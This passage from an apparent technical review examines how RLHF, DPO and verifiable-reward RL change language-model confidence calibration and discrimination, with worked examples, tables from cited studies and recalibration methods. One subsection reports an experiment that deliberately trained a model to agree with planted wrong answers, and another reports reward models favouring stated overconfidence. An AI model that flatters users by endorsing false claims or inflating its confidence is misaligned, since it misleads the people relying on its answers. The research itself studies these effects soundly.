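The log-odds shift by the reward gap divided by β. Whether an answer is true affects its probability only through the reward.

If an answer can be worded in several ways, the solution applies to each wording separately. The answer's total probability is multiplied by the average of exp(r ÷ β) over its wordings and divided by Z. An answer can therefore gain probability merely because raters like how the model usually phrases it.

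### What different rewards do to confidence

Suppose a reference model answers 100 questions with two options each. On the 50 easier questions, it gives its choice a probability of 0.8 and gets 40 right. On the 50 harder ones, it gives its choice 0.6 and gets 30 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its resolution is 0.01.

Raters may prefer whichever answer sounds more plausible, and the model's probabilities may reflect the same plausibility. The reward gap could then be a constant multiple *c* of the original log-odds. In that case, tuning multiplies all log-odds by 1 + c ÷ β, which is the same as lowering the model's temperature. With c = 2β, the log-odds triple, and confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 rise to 0.985 and 0.771. The answers and the ranking of questions by confidence stay the same, so only the reliability term gets worse. Dividing the new log-odds by 3 would restore the original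 confidences.

A reward for style need not depend on the original odds. Suppose raters like the wording of the model's choices on the harder questions, and the reward multiplies the odds of those choices by 8/3. Confidence on the harder questions rises from 0.6 to 0.8, matching confidence on the easier ones, and resolution falls to zero. If the reward multiplied the odds by 6, confidence on the harder questions would reach 0.9, and AUROC would fall from 0.62 to 0.38 because the less reliable answers would have the higher confidence.

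The same shift in confidence can add resolution if it depends on whether each answer is right. Suppose raters recognize 15 of the 30 right answers to the harder questions, and the reward raises confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 only for those 15. Answers at 0.8 are now right 85% of the time, and those at 0.6 only 43%.

| Reward gap | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
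| Proportional to the log-odds | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.232 | 0.62 |
| Style, on all 50 harder questions | 0.010 | 0 | 0.220 | 0.50 |
| Truth, on 15 right answers | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.182 | 0.73 |

Accuracy is 70% in every row, so the uncertainty term is always 0.21. A reward that also favored right answers on questions the model had gotten wrong could change the model's answers and raise its accuracy.

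A single temperature can also restore calibration after the style reward. Dividing the log-odds by about 1.64 lowers confidence from 0.8 to 0.7, which matches the accuracy and brings ECE to zero. The Brier score would still be 0.21, worse than the original 0.20, because the model no longer separates easier questions from harder ones. Restoring calibration with a temperature therefore doesn't show that tuning only rescaled the log-odds.

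### How DPO reaches the same solution

DPO assumes that the probability that a rater prefers A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−u). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF commonly uses to train its reward model. Solving the formula for π* gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Only differences in reward matter to a comparison, so the unknown Z cancels, as *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) shows in its account of the method. The loss for a preferred response w and a rejected response l is

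−ln σ(β ln(π(w) ÷ π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l) ÷ π_ref(l)))

With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing this loss gives the same π* as RLHF with a reward that fits the raters' choices.

The DPO loss is a log score for predicting which response the rater chose, not for the model's probability that an answer is right, so it gives no reason to expect calibrated answers. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between two answers and 60% of raters prefer A. The reward gap that matches this rate is ln 1.5. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.98. If all raters preferred A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew without limit. This fits what Nakkiran and colleagues found for Mistral 7B after DPO.

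### Early evidence from RLHF models

The first measurements came from models that are now old. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its token probabilities looked very poorly calibrated on three sets of questions, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed all three, as expected if tuning had multiplied the log-odds by 2.5. They also noted that earlier RLHF models had shown about as much gender bias as a plain language model at a lower temperature. They described the test as a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't correct. They published calibration curves for the RLHF model but didn't compare AUROC before and after RLHF.

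OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU. Its plots give an ECE of 0.007 before and 0.074 after. A change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the rise, since the two versions averaged 73.7% and 74.0% on a separate set of exams. The plots cover the probabilities of all four options, which makes the ECE smaller than it would be for the chosen option alone. For example, a model that always put probability 1 on one option and was right 75% of the time would have an ECE of 0.25 for its chosen options but 0.125 over all four. The plots show that calibration got worse, but they don't show whether the model's confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

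Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, also looked at separation and found that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE and the AUC of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities. Their AUC, unlike AUROC, is the area under a curve showing accuracy among the most confident 10% of answers, the most confident 20%, and so on up to all of them. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this area would equal the model's accuracy. A fall can therefore mean that the model ranks its answers less well or that it gives more wrong answers.

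"Just Ask for Calibration" mainly found that RLHF models could often state confidence that was better calibrated than the confidence implied by their probabilities. The table compares two measures of confidence on TriviaQA, agreement among ten sampled answers and the model's stated confidence. The last column gives the Brier score after temperature scaling.

| Model | ECE, agreement → stated | AUC, agreement → stated | Scaled Brier, agreement → stated |
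|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.869 → 0.879 | 0.142 → 0.138 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.950 → 0.937 | 0.077 → 0.084 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.915 → 0.839 | 0.117 → 0.160 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.882 → 0.903 | 0.137 → 0.141 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.865 → 0.793 | 0.156 → 0.186 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the agreement method for all five models, but a lower AUC for three of them and a worse scaled Brier score for four. For Claude 1 and Llama 2, asking for a number seems to have improved calibration but worsened separation. Some of the difference between the methods may come from accuracy, because the agreement method uses the most common of ten answers, while stated confidence applies to a single response.

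### Reward models that favor high stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models learn overconfidence directly from reward models. They took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a random confidence score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When the two responses were identical except for the score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with high confidence, even when the response was bad. When the worse response had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward models preferred the worse response much more often than they did without scores. A model trained with DPO, which implicitly defines a reward, had the same bias.

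The formula for π* shows the effect of such a bias. If a response ending in "Confidence: 10" gets a higher reward than the same response ending in "Confidence: 7", tuning raises the odds of the 10 relative to the 7 on every question, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the reward gap were large enough, the model would always state 10, and its stated confidence would have no resolution.

Leng and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm for RLHF. In one run, none of the added prompts asked for a confidence score. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model's bias could affect training. The table shows their results averaged over six sets of questions, each with and without written reasoning.

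| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 54.9% | 0.387 | 0.560 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 59.2% | 0.355 | 0.562 |
| PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 58.8% | 0.403 | 0.522 |

When some prompts asked for confidence, AUROC fell in 11 of the 12 tests. In three of them, it was exactly 0.5 and ECE equaled the error rate, as would happen if the model gave every answer maximum confidence. On an object-counting task, for example, accuracy was 66.3% and ECE was 0.337. For Mistral 7B, AUROC fell less, from an average of 0.58 to 0.56 across the school mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

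Leng and colleagues also conclude that ordinary PPO harms calibration, but the Llama 3 averages don't support this. ECE fell, probably because accuracy rose, and AUROC hardly changed. The bias in reward models is therefore a well-supported explanation when training includes stated confidence. It doesn't directly explain why token probabilities become overconfident, or why calibration would suffer in a model that never stated its confidence during training.

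### Preference collapse

Another proposed cause is the penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, assume a reward model that represents raters perfectly and set the penalty's weight, β, to 1. The tuned model's odds between two responses are then the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, so the tuned model matches the raters only if the reference model was evenly split. For example, if 70% of raters prefer A and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.8, the tuned model gives A a probability of about 0.90.

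Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme case **preference collapse**, in which the reference model's preference is so lopsided that the tuned model ignores the minority view. Their experiments suggest this is common for long responses. When they sampled two responses from Llama 2 7B, the reference model usually gave nearly all of their combined probability to one, whereas the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. Length may be the reason, since each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. Equally good responses of different lengths can therefore have very different probabilities.

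One proposal is to replace the penalty with a term that rewards varied responses, so that the model's probabilities match the share of raters who favor each answer. That would preserve minority opinions, but it would not ensure calibration on factual questions. If 70% of raters believed a myth, the model would assign it a probability of 0.7.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that the collapse spreads to multiple-choice questions. In their account, a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses does the same with options A to D, whether or not the option is right. They tested three models trained with DPO on a mix of general, medical and elementary science questions:

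| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 62.3% | 0.195 | 0.113 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3% | 0.201 | 0.080 |

These results show overconfidence but don't establish its cause. The extreme case in the 2024 theory requires a reference model that already puts almost all its probability on one response. A calibrated model that is unsure between options A and C doesn't meet that condition. For its confidence to collapse, β would have to be small, or the reward would have to favor the option it already rates as more likely. Xiao, Hou and colleagues also picked these models because they were poorly calibrated, and passed over the official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent in their tests. *DiCal* (2026) found the base version of Llama 3.1 8B well calibrated on MMLU and several post-trained versions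 significantly overconfident, so the result may depend on the version. Xiao, Hou and colleagues measured two forms of ECE, accuracy, and how often a model favored the preferred response. None of these metrics shows whether DPO changed how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Answer uncertainty and format preference

A model can be unsure which answer is right, and it can also be unsure how to begin its response. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate the two by writing the probability of an answer as a product:

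P(answer) = P(answer | format) × P(format)

Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of starting its answer with a letter, and when it does, it chooses B with probability 0.8. The token "B" then has probability 0.4, so the model looks underconfident even though its uncertainty about the answer may be perfectly calibrated. He et al. found this pattern in base Llama models when the prompt contained no example questions. Adding five solved examples taught the models the format and made their confidence well calibrated.

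Ideally, preference tuning would change the format of a model's answers without changing their relative odds. This would happen if every response in the preferred format earned the same bonus, because the bonus would cancel out of the reward gap between any two such answers. But when a rater prefers a well-formatted right answer to a badly formatted wrong one, that single choice doesn't show how much the format mattered. He et al. argue that training then pushes the probabilities of both the format and the answer toward certainty. In their tests of 7-billion-parameter models, both SFT and preference tuning raised confidence, even when accuracy did not improve.

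To test the idea, they fine-tuned Llama 13B to judge whether two questions had the same meaning. The answers had the form "(A)" or "(B)", so the opening bracket carried the format and the letter carried the answer. They trained one version only on the bracket, another only on the letter, and a third on both. On MMLU, the bracket-only version had about the same accuracy, ECE and confidence as the base model prompted with five examples. The other two versions were overconfident.

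This is good evidence that a model can learn a format without losing calibration. It is weaker evidence about preference tuning, because the experiment used SFT on a narrow task and then tested on very different questions. The overconfidence could also come from the change of subject. The distinction still helps in interpreting other results. Xiao, Hou and colleagues divided the probability of each option by the total for all four, which removes the format factor, so the overconfidence they measured must lie in the choice among answers. He and colleagues compared accuracy, ECE and average confidence, which can't show whether training on the letter also changed the order of the questions.

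### Fine-tuning toward sycophancy

If rewards unrelated to truth damage calibration, rewarding agreement with false claims should too. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The reward was 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. For comparison, Sahoo fine-tuned another copy on correct answers to trivia questions. All versions answered 1,000 MMLU questions, and Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities they assigned to the answer options.

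| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) |
| SFT on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) |
| GRPO toward sycophancy | 54.9% | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) |

Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. ECE rose by 0.006, and a difference at least that large would often arise by chance (p = 0.38). The training may have been too weak. Before it began, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that its earlier instruction tuning made it resistant. The intervals are also too wide to rule out a modest effect.

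Sahoo then recalibrated all three versions with matrix scaling, which adjusts the probabilities of the four options using a fitted matrix. ECE fell to 0.060 for the starting model, 0.037 after SFT and 0.042 after GRPO. Sahoo interprets the gap between 0.042 and 0.037 as lasting damage from the sycophantic reward. But the starting model had the highest ECE of the three, which is hard to reconcile with this interpretation. The reward also came from a fixed rule rather than human preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary preference tuning.

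### Which component changed

To show that preference tuning harms only the reliability term, researchers would have to measure both worse calibration and unchanged resolution in the same model. None of these experiments did both. Kadavath and colleagues came closest, because a single temperature corrected most of the miscalibration on three tests. But that doesn't show that resolution was unchanged, since a temperature would also have corrected calibration in the style example, where all the resolution was lost.

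The clearest loss of discrimination was in Llama 3 8B's stated confidence when the reward model could reward high scores. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, DPO also lowered the AUROC of Qwen3-4B's self-judgments on mathematics problems. Tian and colleagues found a lower AUC after RLHF, which may be another case or may reflect lower accuracy.

The GPT-4 plots, the Mistral comparison and the experiments on preference collapse and format measure only accuracy and calibration, so they don't show whether discrimination changed. The same is true of the 2023 finding that RLHF did little further harm after SFT. Recalibrating one model's SFT and RLHF checkpoints, then comparing their Brier scores and accuracy, would help settle the question.

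## What reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from checking the answer, so a model can't increase it by sounding plausible to a rater. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which ties it to accuracy but not to calibration.

### Why the reward favors certainty

Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart. Answer A is right for 60 of them and answer B for the other 40. If the model answers A with probability *p*, its expected reward is

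0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The expected reward is highest when the model answers A with probability p = 1, whereas the expected log score is highest at p = 0.6. SFT on the right answers would therefore teach the model to keep a probability of 0.4 on B, while RLVR would teach it to always answer A. Raising p from 0.6 to 1 increases the accuracy of a single response from 52% to 60%. It also increases the model's confidence in A, measured by agreement among samples, from 0.6 to 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same incentive as a reward for guessing when uncertain.

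The KL penalty from the RLHF objective would limit this. The average rewards for A and B differ by 0.2, so the log-odds shift by 0.2 ÷ β. With β = 0.1, the probability of A would rise from 0.6 to only 0.92. But Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that some researchers now leave the penalty out.

### The concentration proof

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that an optimal policy can put all its probability on one response. For a single question, the expected reward is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses:

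J = Σ π(y), over correct y

The expected reward is linear in the response probabilities. The distributions over responses form a simplex, a generalized triangle in which each corner puts probability 1 on one response. A linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner, and here that corner must correspond to a correct response, because a wrong one earns 0. This assumes that training includes no entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many responses.

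According to the proposition, *any* optimal policy does this, but that is true only if the question has a single correct response. Moving probability from a wrong response to a correct one raises J, but moving it between two correct ones leaves J unchanged. Every distribution over correct responses therefore earns the maximum reward of 1, as the proof in the paper's appendix also shows. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states the same result as a theorem. Most questions have many correct responses because a solution can be worded in many ways, so the optimum is rarely unique.

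In practice, GRPO tends to concentrate probability on some correct responses rather than spread it across all of them. It gives every correct response in a sampled group the same positive weight, but a response that the model already writes often appears more times in the group, so its total weight is larger. Lochab and colleagues calculate that the log-odds between two correct responses grow, on average, in proportion to the difference in their probabilities. A response with probability 0.05 is missing from about two-thirds of groups of eight and gets no positive weight from them. In a toy model with three equally likely correct outputs, GRPO collapsed onto one of them by chance.

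An entropy bonus or a KL penalty breaks the tie differently. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the best policy gives each correct response e^(1/τ) times the probability of each wrong one, so all correct responses are equally likely. Wrong responses lose all probability only in the limit as τ goes to zero, although Lochab and colleagues state that a small bonus is enough. Dymetman shows that with a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to its correct responses as β shrinks. A real model may be unable to represent that target. In one of Dymetman's examples, a small β favors a policy that is right 98% of the time but puts probability 0.88 on one response over a policy that is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps the starting model's proportions.

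At every one of these optima the model always answers correctly, so full confidence in the answer would be justified however varied its correct responses are. Ma and colleagues connect the proof to overconfidence by arguing that extreme probabilities learned on training questions carry over to similar questions with different answers. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much it happens. The 100 indistinguishable questions give a more direct reason for overconfidence, because there the reward favors certainty even on the training questions.

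GRPO itself may also add some overconfidence. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that this division pushes predictions of random outcomes toward overconfidence, even when the reward is log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule. Without the division, the predictions were calibrated.

### The Qwen3-8B training run

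Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. They started from the released model, which had already been post-trained, and switched off its extended reasoning. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

The paper defines this confidence as the product of the token probabilities in a response, but the reported values must be averages per token, because the product for a 500-token response would be below 0.01 even if every token had probability 0.99. *C²GSPG* (2025), which Ma and colleagues cite, uses the geometric mean. The geometric mean measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, not the probability that the answer is right. For this reason, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) do not calculate calibration error from such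 scores in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*.

Ma and colleagues also report **positive calibration error** (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

PCE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × (confidence of bin − accuracy of bin), over overconfident bins

They added it because ECE can fall merely because accuracy rises. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

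| Confidence and model | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| Token probability, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

(Two of these averages, recalculated from the individual tests, differ from the printed ones, which are 0.248 for ECE after GRPO and 0.796 for AUROC before it.)

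PCE doesn't fully solve the problem that motivated it, because when a model is overconfident in every bin, PCE equals ECE and falls in the same way as accuracy rises. A rise from 0.312 to 0.362 despite higher accuracy would therefore be strong evidence of growing overconfidence, but the reported values don't fit the formula. PCE adds up some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, yet the PCE reported after GRPO is larger by 0.1. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over only the overconfident answers instead of all answers. In that case, PCE could rise just because the mildly overconfident bins dropped out of the average.

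The gap between average confidence and accuracy didn't clearly increase either. If the confidence curves describe AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), as the paper's text says, the gap fell from about 0.60 to 0.56 because accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%. PCE for stated confidence also fell. The run clearly made the model assign higher probability to its own text, but the evidence that it made overconfidence worse is mixed.

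### What shrinking variance says about resolution

Resolution equals the variance of confidence when a model is perfectly calibrated, but the two can be very different when a model is far from calibrated, as this one was. Its variance of 0.001 therefore doesn't show that its confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example of two equal groups that are right 80% and 40% of the time, confidences of 0.99 and 0.97 would have a variance of only 0.0001, but resolution would still be 0.04.

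When confidences vary little, the information in them is harder to use. Rounding may merge different confidences, and a user is unlikely to treat 0.99 and 0.97 differently. Resolution is also harder to measure, because ten bins of equal width would put nearly all the answers in the top bin. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this.

AUROC is better evidence of how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Ma and colleagues found that it fell on four of the five tests for token probability and on all five for stated confidence, but they give no uncertainty intervals. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, GRPO left Qwen3-4B's average AUROC roughly unchanged.

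Wang and colleagues measured separation within each question, using an AUROC that compares the model's right and wrong responses to the same question. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO and tracked this AUROC on competition problems. It fell steadily as accuracy rose, ending at 0.54, close to chance, for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. This measure ignores differences between questions, so a model could score 0.54 and still be much more confident on easy questions than on hard ones.

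They also offer a theorem as an explanation. GRPO's gradient points toward a larger average gap in log probability between right and wrong responses, but that average can grow while the ranking gets worse. Suppose two right-wrong pairs each have a gap of 0.1 in favor of the right response. If training changes the gaps to 1.0 and −0.2, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but the second pair is now in the wrong order. The theorem shows that GRPO need not improve the ranking, but it doesn't prove that the ranking must get worse.

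### Confidence in the decision token

When a model reasons first and then gives a one-token answer, the probability of that token may carry little information even before RLVR. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions and on judging whether messages were safe. They used 500 training examples for each task and took the probability of the final decision token as the confidence. Averaged over the three model sizes, accuracy and ECE were:

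| Test | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0%, 0.23 | 76.3%, 0.07 | 79.8%, 0.19 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.3%, 0.12 | 86.9%, 0.05 | 91.1%, 0.08 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4%, 0.19 | 86.5%, 0.04 | 88.5%, 0.11 |
| XSTest | 79.8%, 0.19 | 83.0%, 0.09 | 84.6%, 0.15 |

GRPO gave the highest average accuracy on every test, and SFT gave the lowest ECE. After GRPO, ECE was within 0.02 of the error rate on each test, as expected of a model that gives nearly every answer a confidence of 1. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore attribute most of GRPO's reduction in ECE to higher accuracy.

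To find out why confidence stayed so high, they sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. Depending on the model and task, between 95% and nearly 100% of the decision tokens had a probability above 0.99. They conclude that RLVR had no calibrated responses to reinforce. That is true, but a reward for correctness alone wouldn't have favored calibrated responses even if they had been common.

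In a second experiment, Yaldiz and colleagues tested what the decision token depends on by replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. They describe the decision token as an extraction step, in which the model copies the conclusion of its reasoning instead of judging whether that conclusion is right.

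On this account, the model's uncertainty shows in how its reasoning varies between attempts. Suppose 70% of its attempts at a question contain reasoning for A and 30% for B, and each attempt then states the answer its reasoning supports with probability 0.999. Confidence measured from the decision token is then close to 1 in every attempt, while agreement among samples gives A a confidence of 0.7. The model could therefore be well calibrated by agreement even if its decision tokens are badly overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues did not measure agreement.

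Yaldiz and colleagues' comparison also changes the response format along with the training objective, because the SFT models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first. If reasoning makes the decision token uninformative, part of SFT's advantage comes from the response format and not from the training objective. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning would help separate these two effects. They report no AUROC, so the experiment shows little about how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

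### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) had all their models reason before answering. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same set of mathematics problems. The SFT copy learned from a larger model's correct solutions, and the RL copy trained with GRPO. The third copy trained with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the larger model provides a target for each token.

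Their confidence score is the average of minus the log probability over the 20 most likely next tokens. If the model strongly favors one token, the other 19 have tiny probabilities and the score is high. The score isn't a probability, so the experiment can't measure calibration error, only how useful the score is for three decisions:

- Before reasoning, they used the score at the first token to predict whether the model's most common answer to the problem would be right.
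- During reasoning, they stopped a response when its score fell below a threshold.
- After reasoning, they took a vote among only the 10% of responses with the highest average scores, and compared this with a vote among all 256.

| Model | Before: AUROC | During: accuracy with all tokens → 30% of tokens | After: full vote → top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | not reported | 46.2% → 46.4% |
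| SFT | 0.526 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% → 53.5% |

Distillation did best before reasoning, SFT during it and RL after it. The results during reasoning are for AIME 2024, and the others are averages over four tests. SFT's lead during reasoning did not hold on MATH500, a larger and easier test, where distillation gained more from early stopping.

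Before reasoning, the RL model had the lowest AUROC, 0.320, which means that its score tended to be higher on problems it would get wrong. RL had reversed the signal without removing it, since flipping the scale would give an AUROC of 0.68, better than any of the other models. The AIME tests are too small to establish this reversal by themselves, but the AUROC on the 500 problems of MATH500 was also very low, at 0.255.

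Plots of the score during a response help explain the later stages. In the RL model, the scores of right and wrong responses were similar at first and separated once the model had settled on an approach. In the distilled model, wrong responses began to score higher than right ones partway through, which would explain why filtering by the average score hurt it. Scoring only the last 40% of each response raised the RL model's accuracy to 63.5% when the top-scoring 5% of responses voted. Li, Du and colleagues chose that range from the plots for AIME 2024, which is also one of the four tests, but the largest gain was on AIME 2025.

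The result after reasoning seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that GRPO made confidence worse at separating right and wrong responses to the same question. The experiments used different starting models and confidence scores. Wang and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty or entropy bonus, while Li, Du and colleagues used small amounts of both. Nobody has tested which difference matters.

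Anyone claiming that a training method "harms confidence" therefore has to specify when and how they measured confidence, and what it should predict. The RL model would seem to have been harmed most if confidence were measured at its first token, but its finished responses would suggest that RL had helped. They also have to specify which component of confidence they mean, since GRPO improved calibration (lower ECE) but worsened discrimination (lower AUROC) in Ma and colleagues' run. They also need to compare the model with its state before training. In Yaldiz and colleagues' experiment, the decision tokens were overconfident after GRPO, but their probabilities had been just as close to 1 before it.

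## Rescaling confidence after training

A developer can often correct an overconfident model without retraining it. Recalibration keeps the model's answers the same and adjusts each confidence using a function fitted on labeled data. This can greatly lower the reliability term, but it usually makes confidence little or no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Three standard methods

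**Temperature scaling** works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. It divides them all by one positive number T, the temperature. If z_i is the logit of option i, the new probability is

p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z_j ÷ T)

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. The early repair of an RLHF model used T = 2.5. Developers usually pick the T that gives the best log score on questions with known answers. Because T is the only number to fit, a few hundred questions can be enough. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses 300 for most of its tests and tries 311 temperatures between 0.1 and 50.

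**Platt scaling** needs only one score *s* for each answer, such as the log-odds of its confidence, and a record of which answers were right. It fits two numbers, A and B:

new confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(A × s + B)))

It therefore also works for stated confidence, although a stated confidence of exactly 1 needs a small adjustment first because its log-odds are infinite. If B is 0 and A is 1 ÷ T, this is temperature scaling applied to a single number. A nonzero B can move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other, which a temperature can't do.

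**Isotonic regression** is the method that CORP uses to merge groups of answers into a rising curve. With the answers sorted by confidence and y_i equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it finds the values m_i that minimize

Σ (y_i − m_i)², subject to m_1 ≤ m_2 ≤ m_3 ≤ …

Isotonic regression can fit a curve of any rising shape, but it needs more graded answers than the other two methods because it estimates each step of the curve from only the answers on that step.

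The sharpened model from the earlier worked example gave a confidence of 0.99 to answers that were right 80% of the time and 0.8 to answers that were right 40% of the time. The best fits are:

| Method | New confidences | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.098 | 0.040 | 0.71 | 0.298 |
| Temperature on the log-odds, T = 4.3 | 0.75 and 0.58 | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.71 | 0.218 |
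| Platt, A = 0.56 and B = −1.18 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.71 | 0.200 |
| Isotonic | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

### Why resolution and AUROC stay the same

Suppose a strictly increasing function *g* replaces each confidence p with g(p). Two answers get the same new confidence only if they had the same old one, so every group contains the same answers as before. Its share w_k and success rate a_k don't change. Resolution and uncertainty depend only on those shares and rates, so they don't change either. AUROC stays the same because every pair of answers keeps its order. Only the reliability term can move, to

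Σ w_k (g(p_k) − a_k)²

Rescaling leaves resolution unchanged as long as *g* never gives two different confidences the same value, even if *g* isn't increasing. *Calibeating* (2022) defines the refinement score as the lowest Brier score that relabeling the forecasts can achieve, and a one-to-one function only changes the labels. For example, a Platt fit with a negative A would reverse the ranking but keep the same resolution.

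This result applies to the true groups, but rescaling can still change an estimate made from bins. If the two confidences in the example were 0.99 and 0.91, ten equal-width bins would put both in the top bin, and the estimated resolution would be zero. A temperature of 3 would move them to 0.82 and 0.68, which fall in different bins, and the estimate would rise to 0.04. Someone reporting a binned decomposition could mistake this for a gain in discrimination.

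#### Ties from isotonic regression

Isotonic regression gives the same value to all the answers it merges, so it is not strictly increasing. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that, under any proper scoring rule, splitting groups more finely never worsens the refinement score, so merging groups can only lower resolution or leave it unchanged.

Isotonic regression can raise or lower AUROC. On the data used for fitting, AUROC can't fall, because the algorithm merges only groups whose success rates are equal or in the wrong order, and AUROC counts a tie as half. But merging can lower AUROC on new data. Suppose a small calibration sample has five answers at confidence 0.9 and five at 0.5, with three right in each group. Isotonic regression gives all ten a confidence of 0.6. If the true success rates are 80% and 40%, merging the groups lowers AUROC from 0.71 to 0.5 and resolution from 0.04 to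 zero.

The loss in AUROC is usually much smaller with more data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) applied isotonic regression to the average token probabilities of nine reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions. Averaged over 36 combinations of model and dataset, ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.069 and the Brier score from 0.222 to 0.167, while AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.647. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, creates many more ties. In tests of general classifiers, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that histogram binning lowered AUROC and isotonic regression gave the best AUROC of the methods compared.

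### The exception with more than two options

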